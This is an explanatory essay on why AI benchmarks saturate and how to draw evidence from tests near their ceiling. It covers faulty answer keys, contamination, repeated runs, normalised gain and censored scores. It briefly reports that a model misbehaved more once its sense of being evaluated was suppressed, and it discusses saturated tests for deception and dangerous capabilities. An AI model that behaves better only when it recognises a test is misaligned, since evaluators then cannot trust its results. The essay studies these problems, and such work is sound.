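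Faulty keys can also make a saturated test look as if it has room left. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 programming problems, a model must repair a fault in real software, and automatic checks decide whether the repair works. Between roughly August 2025 and February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which seemed to leave 19 points of headroom. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems.

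Many of the checks rejected correct repairs. In one problem, they required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. In another, they covered three separate faults although the instructions described only one. If nobody can reasonably solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the practical ceiling is about 84%, and the best model was roughly 3 points below it instead of 19. The ceiling could be lower still, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. The flawed checks remained even though three experts had reviewed every candidate problem in 2024, before OpenAI settled on the 500.

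Some models had information about SWE-bench Verified problems that the instructions did not give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the checks required a setting that the instructions did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced it. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, each could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Near and above the practical ceiling, a higher score may therefore show only that a model was trained on more of the test. OpenAI has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

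Tests written by experts can also contain faulty questions. Mathematicians wrote and checked the questions in FrontierMath, which can take a specialist hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original set. If a correct solver would have received no credit for any of these problems, it could have scored at most about 58% on the old version.

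Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version but ranked in a similar order. Claude Fable 5, which led at the time, reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. The faulty version had therefore ranked models reasonably well but badly understated how close they were to solving every problem. In a judgement-transfer test, understating scores is more damaging than misranking models, because the researcher needs to know how much the teaching could still raise scores.

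In auditing the older tests, Vendrow and colleagues examined questions that at least one model had missed, and in auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined problems that o3 often failed. Neither method would find a wrong key that the models agree with. Repairs based on these audits therefore mostly raise scores and leave in place the errors that models and test writers share. The charity test had such an error, because the guide and the key contained the same mistake. A second practitioner who answered the cases without seeing the key might have caught it, but a list of the model's failures would not have revealed it.

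Of the 60 tests that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 40 had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguity and contamination. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a test with known faults as the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

### Whether one model, or one guide, is better

Near-equal scores at the ceiling support neither the claim that one model is better than another nor the claim that the two are equally good. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares five models from three companies. All five scored between 98.0% and 99.3% on a simulated technical-support task for telephone customers, but they ranged from 13.6% to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles mentioned above. Models with nearly identical scores on one test can therefore differ greatly in other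 respects, though the puzzle scores don't show which model is best at technical support.

A difference between two models can also be clear from their individual answers but not from their total scores. The two models that scored 96% and 94% on 400 cases made 16 and 24 errors. If the weaker model missed all 16 cases that the stronger one missed, they differ on eight cases, all in favour of the stronger model, and the exact paired test gives p = 0.008. If they have no errors in common, they differ on 40 cases, split 24 to 16 in favour of the stronger model, and p is about 0.27.

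The claim that the guide worked also compares the taught model with the same model without the guide, so the taught model's 20 out of 20 gives the claim very little support. If both arms had scored 20 out of 20, that would not show that the guide is useless either, because it might still have changed the advice on harder cases that the test did not contain.

The result is good evidence that the taught model's accuracy is above 80%, which limits how much harm the guide could have done. The researcher can report that the guide did not severely damage the model's advice on ordinary cases, though this is a limited finding from a test meant to measure improvement.

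### Ruling out a dangerous tendency or ability

Developers also test models for tendencies they hope not to find, such as deceiving users. A perfect score on such a test means that the model never misbehaved during it. This supports a limit on how often the model would misbehave in similar situations, but the test could miss a tendency that appears only in rare or quite different ones. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that certain kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated.

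In tests for dangerous abilities, a high score is the worrying result. Developers often cannot test the dangerous activity itself, so they use easier tasks that any model capable of the activity should also be able to do. A model that fails these tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

Suppose we are worried that a model could replace a junior AI researcher, and we test it on 20 short programming tasks. A model capable of the whole job would presumably pass each task about 95% of the time. If the tasks are independent, it would pass 12 or fewer only about three times in a million, so a score of 12 is strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. A fully capable model would pass all 20 about 36% of the time, but so would a model that is just as good at short tasks and hopeless at running a project for weeks. The likelihood ratio is therefore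 1, which means a perfect score doesn't help us tell the two apart.

A low score is reassuring only if the test setup let the model perform at its best. On one of Anthropic's automated research tests, Claude Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard version, so testers using only the standard version would have underestimated what the model could do.

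Anthropic's system card states that several of its tests could no longer rule out a capability. Anthropic had set scores in advance below which it could easily conclude that a model was unable to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. Anthropic still concluded that the model lacked the ability, relying mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees.

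The card is more direct about computer attacks, describing all of Anthropic's existing tests in this area as saturated and no longer able to track progress or give meaningful signals about future models. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, the model scored close to 100% when it had 30 attempts at each task. Allowing 30 attempts is generous, since a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a task about 96% of the time. But it suits a test for danger because an attacker can also try repeatedly.

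On another security test, CyberGym, the model scored 66% with one attempt, which would not normally count as near a ceiling. Anthropic seems to use "saturated" here to mean that the test is no longer useful for judging risk, even if scores could still rise.

In Anthropic's biology trial, by contrast, the protocols people produced with the model's help still contained critical errors that would have made them fail. Those errors gave the company some grounds for concluding that the model had not reached its next danger threshold for biological weapons, although it described this conclusion as less clear than it would like.

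The problem persists with newer models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training had scored in the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation on a test that involved running an influence campaign. The company noted that the test appeared to be saturated.

Once tests can no longer rule out an ability, developers rely on weaker evidence. The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models for such risks, criticises the staff survey in particular in Anthropic's argument about automated research. The lowest answer employees could give to the main question was that the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who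 thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, and four then chose the lowest option, while one never answered the question directly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate on its own, since saturation had left the question open, so it relied on other evidence. This included its own measurements of the model and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field.

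### A measurement at the edge of its test

METR's own measurements have since reached the same limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and runs the model on it six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this chance falls to 50%. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

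In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR now notes on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model succeeded on three of them, the exact 95% interval for its true rate would run from 15% to 95%. Making six attempts at each task helps less than one might expect, because a model tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks every time. METR found that, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model passed every task in the set, the fitted curve would never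 fall to 50%, so there would be no finite horizon to report, just as a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability.

"At least 16 hours" means that the best estimate is at or beyond the longest horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure. It is not a guaranteed minimum. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so that is the minimum the data support with the usual confidence. The measurement is good evidence that the model could often complete a full working day of expert programming, but poor evidence about whether its horizon was 20 hours or 50.

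METR therefore declines to give precise figures above 16 hours and warns against using estimates in that range to make comparisons or project the trend. It adds that the same tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the public models of the time.

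## Getting information from a test that is near its ceiling

The charity researcher has 20 cases on which the base model's answers match the key about 95% of the time. Before asking the practitioners to write harder cases, the researcher can try to learn more from these by running them more often, grading them more finely or analysing the scores differently. All of these methods work only if the model's replies differ in some way that the original score didn't show.

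### Running every case several times

Suppose a researcher runs each case eight times and counts it as passed only if all eight replies agree with the key. A model with a 95% chance of agreeing on each run passes a case 66% of the time (0.95^8), and a model with a 99% chance passes it 92% of the time, so a gap of 4 points becomes a gap of 26. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, where k is the number of runs. Anthropic used the opposite rule on Cybench, where one success in 30 attempts was enough.

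All of the added sensitivity comes from the extra runs, not the wider gap. With one run of 20 cases, the expected 4-point difference is only 0.75 standard errors. With eight runs, the expected difference is about 2.1 standard errors, whether we average all 160 replies or count the cases with eight successes. The all-eight rate is still worth reporting, because someone who relies on a model's advice every week cares how often it will go a long time without a mistake.

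The all-eight rate can also show whether the errors are concentrated in a few cases. The 66% figure applies if the model has the same 95% chance of getting each case right. If it always gets 19 cases right and always misses the misspent grant, its average and its all-eight rate are both 95%.

A researcher who has made more than k runs of a case should not simply raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives too high an answer on average. With c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all of them:

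pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For 9 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20%, while 0.9^8 would give 43%.

Repeating a test on the same situations does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few of them. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models rated the same 20 texts, with 400 attempts per text under each of three prompts. One prompt included a low score from an earlier evaluation, which lowered Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ratings by 0.71 points on average. Despite the thousands of ratings, the 95% interval ran from 0.25 to 1.14 points, because the effect varied from text to text and there were only 20 texts.

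Repetition also measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. A model that defaults to waiting for full figures in the grant case may recommend waiting in all eight runs.

### Grading more finely

The charity key marks each reply right or wrong. A checklist could instead give separate marks for naming the right first step, saying whom to tell, setting a deadline and warning against premature accusations. If the guide improved any of these, the score could rise even on cases the model already passed.

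Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *SkillForgeBench* that a coarse criterion can hide differences between models. They built 842 tasks from publicly available skills and wrote separate requirements for the finished work and for how the model carried it out. They compared three models from different parts of their ranking in detail. All three produced the requested file or document at similar rates but differed much more on the finer requirements, especially on following the prescribed steps and checking the result.

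A finer scale helps only if the extra detail reflects the quality of the advice. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro had four language models grade the same texts from 1 to 5 under different instructions. When the instructions were in the language of the text, Gemma 3's average rating rose by 0.83 points and Aya Expanse's fell by 0.32. A researcher who changed the grading prompt between arms could therefore mistake either shift for an effect of the guide.

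Side-by-side comparison needs no scale. A grader sees the guided and unguided replies to each case in random order, without labels, and chooses the better one. All 20 cases can contribute evidence, including the 19 where both replies were right. By the same coin-toss test, the guided replies would have to win 15 of the 20 comparisons to pass the usual threshold (p = 0.041), since 14 wins give p = 0.115.

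Graders may prefer a reply because it is longer or more confident. Language-model graders are also sensitive to which reply comes first, and showing every pair in both orders deals with this. Removing labels may not hide the source of a reply. If the guide uses a distinctive phrase such as "same-day disclosure" and the model repeats it, the grader can tell which reply is which.

Even if the guided replies clearly win, the model may not have picked up the practitioners' judgement about when to ring the funder. The guided replies might be better organised, which is a real improvement in the advice, but still recommend exactly what the unguided ones did.

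### Looking at the cases below the ceiling

If repeated runs show that the model sometimes fails a few cases, the researcher can analyse those cases separately. The baseline should come from fresh runs, to avoid regression to the mean. The charity test may have only two or three such cases, too few for a useful estimate. Larger studies can use this method to check whether a ceiling distorted their main result, and three from 2026 did so in different ways.

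In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, read six lines asserting a particular wrong answer, and then answer again. The models switched away from a correct answer 66.5% of the time when the lines had no named source and 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of experts. A simple request to double-check made them switch only 10.3% of the time.

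Hu and Qu repeated the analysis on questions where a model gave its first answer a probability below 0.9, because models that were almost certain might have reacted differently. The switching rate without a source rose to 77.3%. The expert panel added 11.0 points (95% interval 4.7 to 17.2), compared with 12.9 points in the full data. The main findings therefore do not depend on the questions where the models were nearly certain at first.

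The same restriction caused trouble in a smaller experiment with two of the models, where switching rates were already very high. Hu and Qu varied a short phrase saying where the wrong answer came from:

| Source given for the wrong answer | All questions | Initial confidence below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| "An expert" | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| "A retrieved reference" | 98.9% | 100.0% |
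| An unrelated random string | 52.0% | 69.3% |

Removing the confident answers pushed the first three rows to the top of the switching scale. The restricted data still show that the random string is less persuasive, but they can no longer show whether an expert is more persuasive than no source at all. A researcher who filters cases to avoid one ceiling should check that the filter hasn't created another.

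In the study of anchoring, the ceiling might have produced some of the fall in ratings that the researchers attributed to the earlier low score. Graders used a scale from 0 to 5, and if a text already scores close to 5, almost any disturbance can only lower its rating. To check, the researchers measured each text's distance from the ceiling and estimated how the fall changed with it. The fall was 0.21 points smaller for each additional point of distance (interval 0.01 to 0.41), which fits the ceiling explanation. After they adjusted for the model and the type of text, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.05 to 0.65).

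They then kept only the 60 combinations of model and text with an average initial rating between 3.0 and 4.5. Ratings fell in 50 of them, and the average fall over all 60 was 0.23 points, close to the 0.25 average across all eight models. The ceiling may have contributed to the overall fall, but it can't explain why ratings fell nearly as much when they had plenty of room to move in either direction.

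A regression like this needs precise baselines because the initial rating is used to calculate both the distance from the ceiling and the change. If that rating is too high by chance, the distance looks too small and the fall too large. With hundreds of ratings per text, this random error is small, but with one run per case it could create the whole pattern.

Mehrabi and colleagues checked whether their ceiling came from the graders or from what they were grading. Most of their texts were human-written reference answers and translations, and the average rating was above 4.5 out of 5 for question answering and for translations with a reference. That left the nine grading prompts little room to differ. The researchers therefore gave some of the graders real output from language models, for translation and summarisation:

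| Ratings | Aya 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, reference texts | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.31 |
| Average, real output | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation, reference texts | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation, real output | 1.41 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

The graders could evidently give lower marks, so the high scores came largely from the choice of texts. But a wider spread doesn't prove that the marks were accurate. On a separate set of translations involving African languages, the graders' marks correlated with human ratings at only 0.22 to 0.46.

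The charity researcher could do something similar by giving the grader some deliberately mediocre advice. If that advice also gets full marks, better cases won't help until the grading improves.

Agreement between graders is also hard to measure near a ceiling. Suppose two graders each give a 5 to 95% of replies, at random, and a 4 to the rest. They would agree about 90.5% of the time without any shared judgement. Statistics such as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa correct for this chance agreement, so an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only about 0.05. Mehrabi and colleagues found that kappa was very low for their reference texts, and attributed this to the skewed scores because raw agreement was substantial. Neither raw agreement nor kappa gives much evidence about whether the graders could agree on which advice is better.

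### Gain as a share of the headroom

Normalised gain is the improvement divided by the headroom, and it is meant to compare teaching across different starting points. The physicist Richard Hake used it in a 1998 survey of about six thousand students in introductory mechanics classes that began with different levels of knowledge. Li and colleagues used it in SkillsBench, running each of the 87 tasks three times in each arm. Skills raised the pass rate in all 18 combinations of model and software, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

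Four of the combinations show how the two measures can disagree:

| Software and model | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 | 31.8% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |

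Skills helped MiniMax M2.7 slightly more than GPT-5.5 in points, but considerably less as a share of what was left to gain. The first three rows have almost the same normalised gain, even though their raw gains differ by more than 7 points. Reporting both measures and the starting score lets readers see where a ranking depends on which measure is used.

SkillsBench suits this measure because its baselines leave a lot of room for improvement. One extra success among the 261 runs in an arm changes the normalised gain by about 0.6 percentage points at the average baseline. In the charity test, one extra success was enough for a normalised gain of 100%. One extra failure would have produced −100%, and two −200%.

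Chance alone could easily produce these figures. If the guide does nothing and the model has a 95% chance of getting each case right in both arms, the unguided run will be perfect 36% of the time, leaving no headroom and making the normalised gain undefined. In another 23% of comparisons, the unguided run will contain at least one error and the guided run none, so a useless guide will get a normalised gain of 100%.

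The measure also assumes that closing the same share of the headroom is an equal achievement from any starting score. A rise from 95% to 99% is a normalised gain of 80%, while a rise from 30% to 80% is a gain of only 71%. On the ability scale of item response theory, the second rise is larger, at 2.23 units compared with 1.65 for the first. I see no general reason to prefer either scale, so a conclusion that holds on only one of them is fragile.

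Errors in the answer key make the headroom uncertain. If the real ceiling is 92%, a rise from 85% to 90% closes 71% of the achievable gap, but the formula gives 33% because it assumes a ceiling of 100%.

### Gain at different baselines

An average gain can conceal that a model improved greatly where it started badly and not at all where it started well. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) therefore recommend reporting gains separately by baseline level. They tested models on 12 kinds of investment task, with and without packages of expert instructions and working software tools. The packages raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1, excluding one model that failed every task.

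Grouping the 12 kinds of task by their baseline gives:

| Baseline score | Kinds of task | Average baseline | Average gain | Gain as a share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 32% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 29% |
| Above 0.5 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 27% |

The gain in points falls by more than two thirds from the first row to the last, but the gain as a share of headroom hardly changes. Most of the decline is therefore what we would expect if the packages closed a similar fraction of the headroom in every row.

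However, these averages hide large differences in gain, even where baselines were similar. In the middle row, the gain was 0.47 for choosing an unconstrained portfolio and 0.07 for explaining what drove a company's results, with almost identical baselines. Bek and colleagues also repeated the comparison with different agent software. For choosing a portfolio under constraints, the baseline barely changed (0.15 and 0.18), but the gain was 0.36 with the first software and 0.09 with the second. They offer the ceiling explanation only as a hypothesis, and these cases show that a low baseline leaves room for a large gain but does not make one likely.

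Across the 18 combinations in SkillsBench, the correlation between baseline and gain was about −0.03. In SkillAudit it was −0.90, but the baselines there were much higher, up to 76%, while those in SkillsBench ran from 16% to 52%. Headroom probably has little effect on gain until a model has used up most of it.

SkillForgeBench seems to show the opposite pattern, with stronger models gaining more. Its strict score counts a task as complete only if the finished work meets every requirement. Skills raised this score by 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 (from 21.7% to 40.9%) and by 5.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 6.8% to 12.6%). Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at turning guidance into complete work.

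The results differ on the loose score, which is the average share of requirements met. Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points, Haiku 4.5 gained 5.7, and all eight models gained between 5.1 and 7.4.

All-or-nothing scoring could produce much of this contrast by itself. If the requirements are independent and there are effectively k of them per task, the strict score is the loose score raised to the power k. Setting k = 5.8 reproduces both models' strict scores with skills. With the same k, the loose gains would become strict gains of about 14 points for Opus 4.8 and 5 for Haiku 4.5. This gap of about 9 points is roughly two thirds of the observed difference between the two models' strict gains. The rest may arise because Opus 4.8 is better at using guidance, or because the independence assumption is only rough.

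A breakdown of results by baseline score should state the scoring rule, because the same improvement in meeting individual requirements can look equal across models under one rule and three times as large for the strongest model under another.

### Treating top scores as censored

When graders use a rating scale, the researcher can treat a top rating as "5 or better" and estimate what lies beyond it. The usual tool is the Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin. It supposes that each reply has an underlying quality y*, which the scale records only up to its maximum c:

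y* = α + β × taught + ε, and the recorded score is the smaller of y* and c

"Taught" is 1 for replies with the guide and 0 for the others, so β is the guide's effect. The error ε is normally distributed with the same spread in both arms. The calculation uses the actual value of any rating below the maximum, but for a top rating it uses only the probability that y* is at least c.

Suppose the quality of the advice averages 4.5 without the guide and 5.5 with it, with a standard deviation of 1. On a scale that stops at 5, the recorded averages would be about 4.30 and 4.80, so half of the one-point improvement would be lost. But the share of top ratings would rise from 31% to 69%. If quality is normally distributed, those shares correspond to averages half a standard deviation below and above the ceiling, so the statistical model can use them to recover the missing half point.

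The recovery depends on the assumed shape of the curve above 5, where there are no observations to check it. If the guide changes how much the advice varies as well as how good it is, the estimate will be wrong. Real ratings are also whole numbers, so a model of ordered categories suits them better, but it too needs an assumption about the underlying quality.

The Tobit model also requires that performance could be better than the top score can show. Someone who recalls all five words in a memory test could presumably have recalled a sixth. But if the right advice is to telephone the funder today, a reply that says so can't be more correct on that point. The model therefore has no obvious use on the charity test's original right-or-wrong marks.

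If every rating in the guided arm is a 5, the model has no finite estimate of the effect, for the same reason that a perfect score has no finite ability estimate.

### Linking to a harder test

Researchers can also use item response theory to place an easy test and a harder existing test on one scale, if some models have taken both. Suppose a middling model gets 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, their difficulties are three units apart. Two stronger models, one unit apart in ability, might then score 95% and 98% on the easy test but 50% and 73% on the hard one. The hard test separates them, and researchers can report the result on the same scale as the older scores.

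Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the available scores from many tests to jointly estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each test. Models of different generations can then be placed on one scale, even if they have few tests in common. Tests that the newest models have saturated still help to place older models.

The method assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the differences between models. This assumption may work for broad comparisons, but teaching usually changes a narrower ability. In SkillsBench, skills raised pass rates by 28.8 points on natural-science tasks (from 42.0%) and by 9.7 points on mathematics and operations research (from 45.7%). A rise in general ability alone would not produce such different gains from similar baselines.

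The harder test for the charity guide would have to cover the decisions that the guide discusses. A difficult mathematics test could measure the base model's general ability precisely without showing whether its answers about when to ring a funder are now right.

None of these methods can detect an effect on recommendations if the base model already gives the keyed answer on every run of every case. The all-eight rate is then 100%, no cases remain below the ceiling, and the normalised gain requires division by zero. The practitioners' advice about misspent grants might still be excellent, but the researcher needs at least one case where following it would change the model's recommendation.

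## Why a capable model passes judgement tests before it is taught anything

Before asking the practitioners for new cases, the charity researcher should find out why the unguided model's answers match the key on 19 of the old ones. The model may already know the practitioners' advice, in which case the guide can add little in these situations. Or the cases may be answerable without the advice, in which case the guide could still be valuable, and better cases would show whether it is.

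### Models on tests written for people

Situational judgement tests, written for human applicants, indicate how well models can do without being taught. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, gave five chatbots a 12-situation teamwork test. For each situation, the test taker picks the best and the worst of four actions, and total scores range from −24 to +24. The scoring key came from 109 experts and was not publicly available. Over ten runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4. The weakest chatbot, Gemini, averaged 13.9, close to the average of 14.2 among 276 pilot applicants.

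Claude got the same four of the 24 picks wrong in all ten runs, which accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points it lost. Between 59% and 69% of the human applicants got each of those four right. One was the best action in the ninth situation, which none of the five chatbots identified in a combined 50 runs. So a model's average score can be close to the maximum even when the test contains a few cases where the experts disagree with the model's default answer.

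Other tests left even less room for improvement. In *Ethical and Professional Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Lin, Kurapati and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered more than 95% of a practice test for American medical school applicants correctly. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, OpenAI's o1 got 39 of 40 questions right, while users of the question bank averaged 64%. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025), six models averaged 81% on five tests where people had averaged 56%.

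Newer models have not reached the ceiling on every test of this kind. In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave six free chatbots a practice paper for British doctors applying for specialty training. The chatbots averaged 66% of the marks. They got 80.3% on questions that asked for the three best actions from a list, but 57.2% on questions that asked them to put four or five actions in order.

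The scoring rule may explain much of this difference. An action earns a mark only in its exact position, so a ranking of five actions with two neighbours swapped loses two marks and scores 60%. A ranking that puts the last action first scores zero, even if the other four are in the right order. An average of 57% could therefore come from rankings that are nearly right. Guessing does not explain the difference, because random answers would score about 37.5% on the first kind of question and 21% on the second, and correcting for that leaves the gap almost unchanged. No people took the test alongside the chatbots for comparison.

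### Routes to an untaught pass

The expert advice may be in the model's training data. Suppose a charity cannot pay next week's tax bill, and the keyed answer is to contact the tax office before the deadline and propose instalments. Tax offices and accountants have published that advice many times. The researcher can check by leaving out the case and asking the model what a small charity should do if it can't pay a tax bill. If the model gives the keyed answer, it had already learned that advice.

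A model can know the advice without having seen the answer key, and seeing the key seems to matter less than one might expect. The models that Mittelstädt and colleagues tested scored high even though the key was unpublished. The test paper that Ahmed and colleagues used has been online since 2023, with its key and explanations, yet the chatbots lost a third of the marks. The two tests differ too much for a close comparison, but a model evidently doesn't need the key to do well.

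Ordinary good practice is a second route, because so much expert advice agrees with it. Suppose a trustee offers to lend the charity £10,000. The keyed answer is to get the terms in writing, check that the charity's rules allow the loan, and let the other trustees decide. A model could work this out from general ideas about conflicts of interest. To see how far such ideas go, the researcher can write one stock reply: collect the records, tell the chair, take professional advice, and do nothing in haste. A grader then marks this reply against the key for every case. If it passes 14 of the 20, those 14 cases can't show what the guide adds. (Giving the model a general instruction to be careful is a related check, but it belongs among the comparison arms.)

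Sometimes the case itself gives the answer away. A practitioner who wants to illustrate early disclosure might write:

> A charity has spent £3,000 of a grant on the wrong thing. The funder's last newsletter praised another charity for owning up quickly. The finance manager wants to wait for full figures, which would take three weeks. What should the director do?

The newsletter and the word "although" both hint that the telephone is the answer. Writers add such details because they know the lesson and want the case to be fair. The researcher can delete the suspicious details and run the case again. If the model's recommendation changes, the details were giving away the answer.

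It is hard to write a task that doesn't reveal the points it is marked on, even with explicit instructions. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks from the expert instructions in SkillsBench, telling it to state the goal but leave out what the instructions teach. Of the 182 tasks they could score, only 92 revealed none of the points on the marking scheme. Arnal and colleagues had a model screen every executive question for hints that revealed its checklist.

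Multiple-choice questions can also give the answer away through their options. If the choices for the missing receipts are to ignore them, accuse the volunteer in public, collect the bank records and tell the chair, or close the charity, a model can choose correctly without a guide. To test for this, the researcher can show the model the four options without the situation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a much higher rate means that the options largely reveal the answer. As another check, the researcher can remove the options and ask the model for advice in its own words.

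The errors that Mittelstädt and colleagues recorded show that models are good at ruling out bad options. Across all the chatbots, 70% of picks were right, 19% were the second most suitable action, and only 1% were the least suitable. A question will therefore be easy for such a model unless at least two of its options are reasonable.

A marking scheme can produce the same result with free-text answers. Suppose the grant case has five requirements: summarise the problem correctly, identify who is affected, list next steps, suggest legal advice, and tell the funder the same day. A reply that recommends waiting three weeks can meet the first four and score 80%. The researcher should note in advance which requirements depend on the guide and score those separately.

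Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort requirements by whether meeting them needed information from the expert instructions. In their own tasks, 69.2% of the requirements did, compared with 49.4% in a public collection called Tessl-single. Any competent attempt would satisfy the rest, such as a requirement to produce a file. Even among the requirements classified as needing the instructions, 10% were too easy, because all four models tested met them in every run without the instructions. One example was a rule against using a catch-all data type in a program, which the instructions stated but the models always followed without them.

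Generous grading also inflates scores. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked 99 requirements close to the pass mark, it judged 9% of the original grader's full marks to be unsupported. Wang and colleagues estimate that such errors raised unaided scores near the pass mark by about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Testing the model without the guidance

Wang and colleagues studied a practical version of the charity researcher's problem. Public libraries hold up to about 100,000 skills, the folders of expert instructions that SkillsBench tests. Newer models no longer need some of them, and the team wanted to identify which ones a given model could do without.

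An obvious method is to compare scores with and without the skill and retire it if the gain is close to zero. But a gain of zero can arise in two very different ways:

| State | Score without the skill | Score with the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model already has the ability | High | High | Near zero |
| The skill works | Low | High | Large |
| The model fails with or without the skill | Low | Low | Near zero |

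Wang and colleagues tested a published rule that retires a skill if its gain is within 0.10 of zero. With Qwen3.6-27B, the rule retired 57.5% of the skills in the last row, where the model still needed help. Repeating the runs cannot fix this, because the true gain is near zero in both the first and last rows.

They therefore propose using the model's score without the skill to decide. The model attempts a task three times, and the score is the average share of the skill-dependent requirements it meets. A score of at least 0.8 makes the skill a candidate for retirement. When the same scores determine both the row and the decision, this rule by definition never retires a skill in the last row. In a fairer check, the team took the row from one task and the decision from another. The gain rule then retired 45% of the skills that the model still needed help with, and the unaided-score rule retired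 14%, though this check had only 29 such decisions.

A high unaided score could still mean that the task never needed the skill. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues required the skill to raise the score of at least one of the three other models by more than 0.1 on the same task. Of 1,165 tasks, 72.4% met this condition, but only 52.6% of tasks with an unaided score of 0.8 or more did. For nearly half of the tasks that seemed mastered, therefore, the skill gave none of the other models a gain that large.

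The charity researcher can borrow the method by running the 20 cases on a weaker model. If the weaker model improves from 12 correct to 18 with the guide, the cases probably depend on advice that the stronger model already knows. If it gets 19 right without the guide, the cases probably need only ordinary good practice. Some ambiguity remains because both models may have read the same advice. Wang and colleagues suggest including a weak model partly because a group of strong models would eventually stop benefiting from anything.

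One case is also a poor guide to whether the model knows a principle. When Wang and colleagues wrote second tasks for the same skills, the unaided scores on the two sets of tasks had a reliability of only 0.41, where 1 would mean they ranked the skills identically. Running three tasks once each misclassified 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. To learn whether a model knows when to ring a funder, a researcher should test it on several different grant problems.

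The team also deleted the 18 skills that their rule retired from SkillsBench, which had no detectable effect on the average score (a loss of −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4). Deleting every skill lowered the score by 19.1 points. This suggests that the model could manage without the 18. It is weak evidence that their rule is better than the others, because deletions under the gain rules had no detectable effect either.

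### Tests that still leave room

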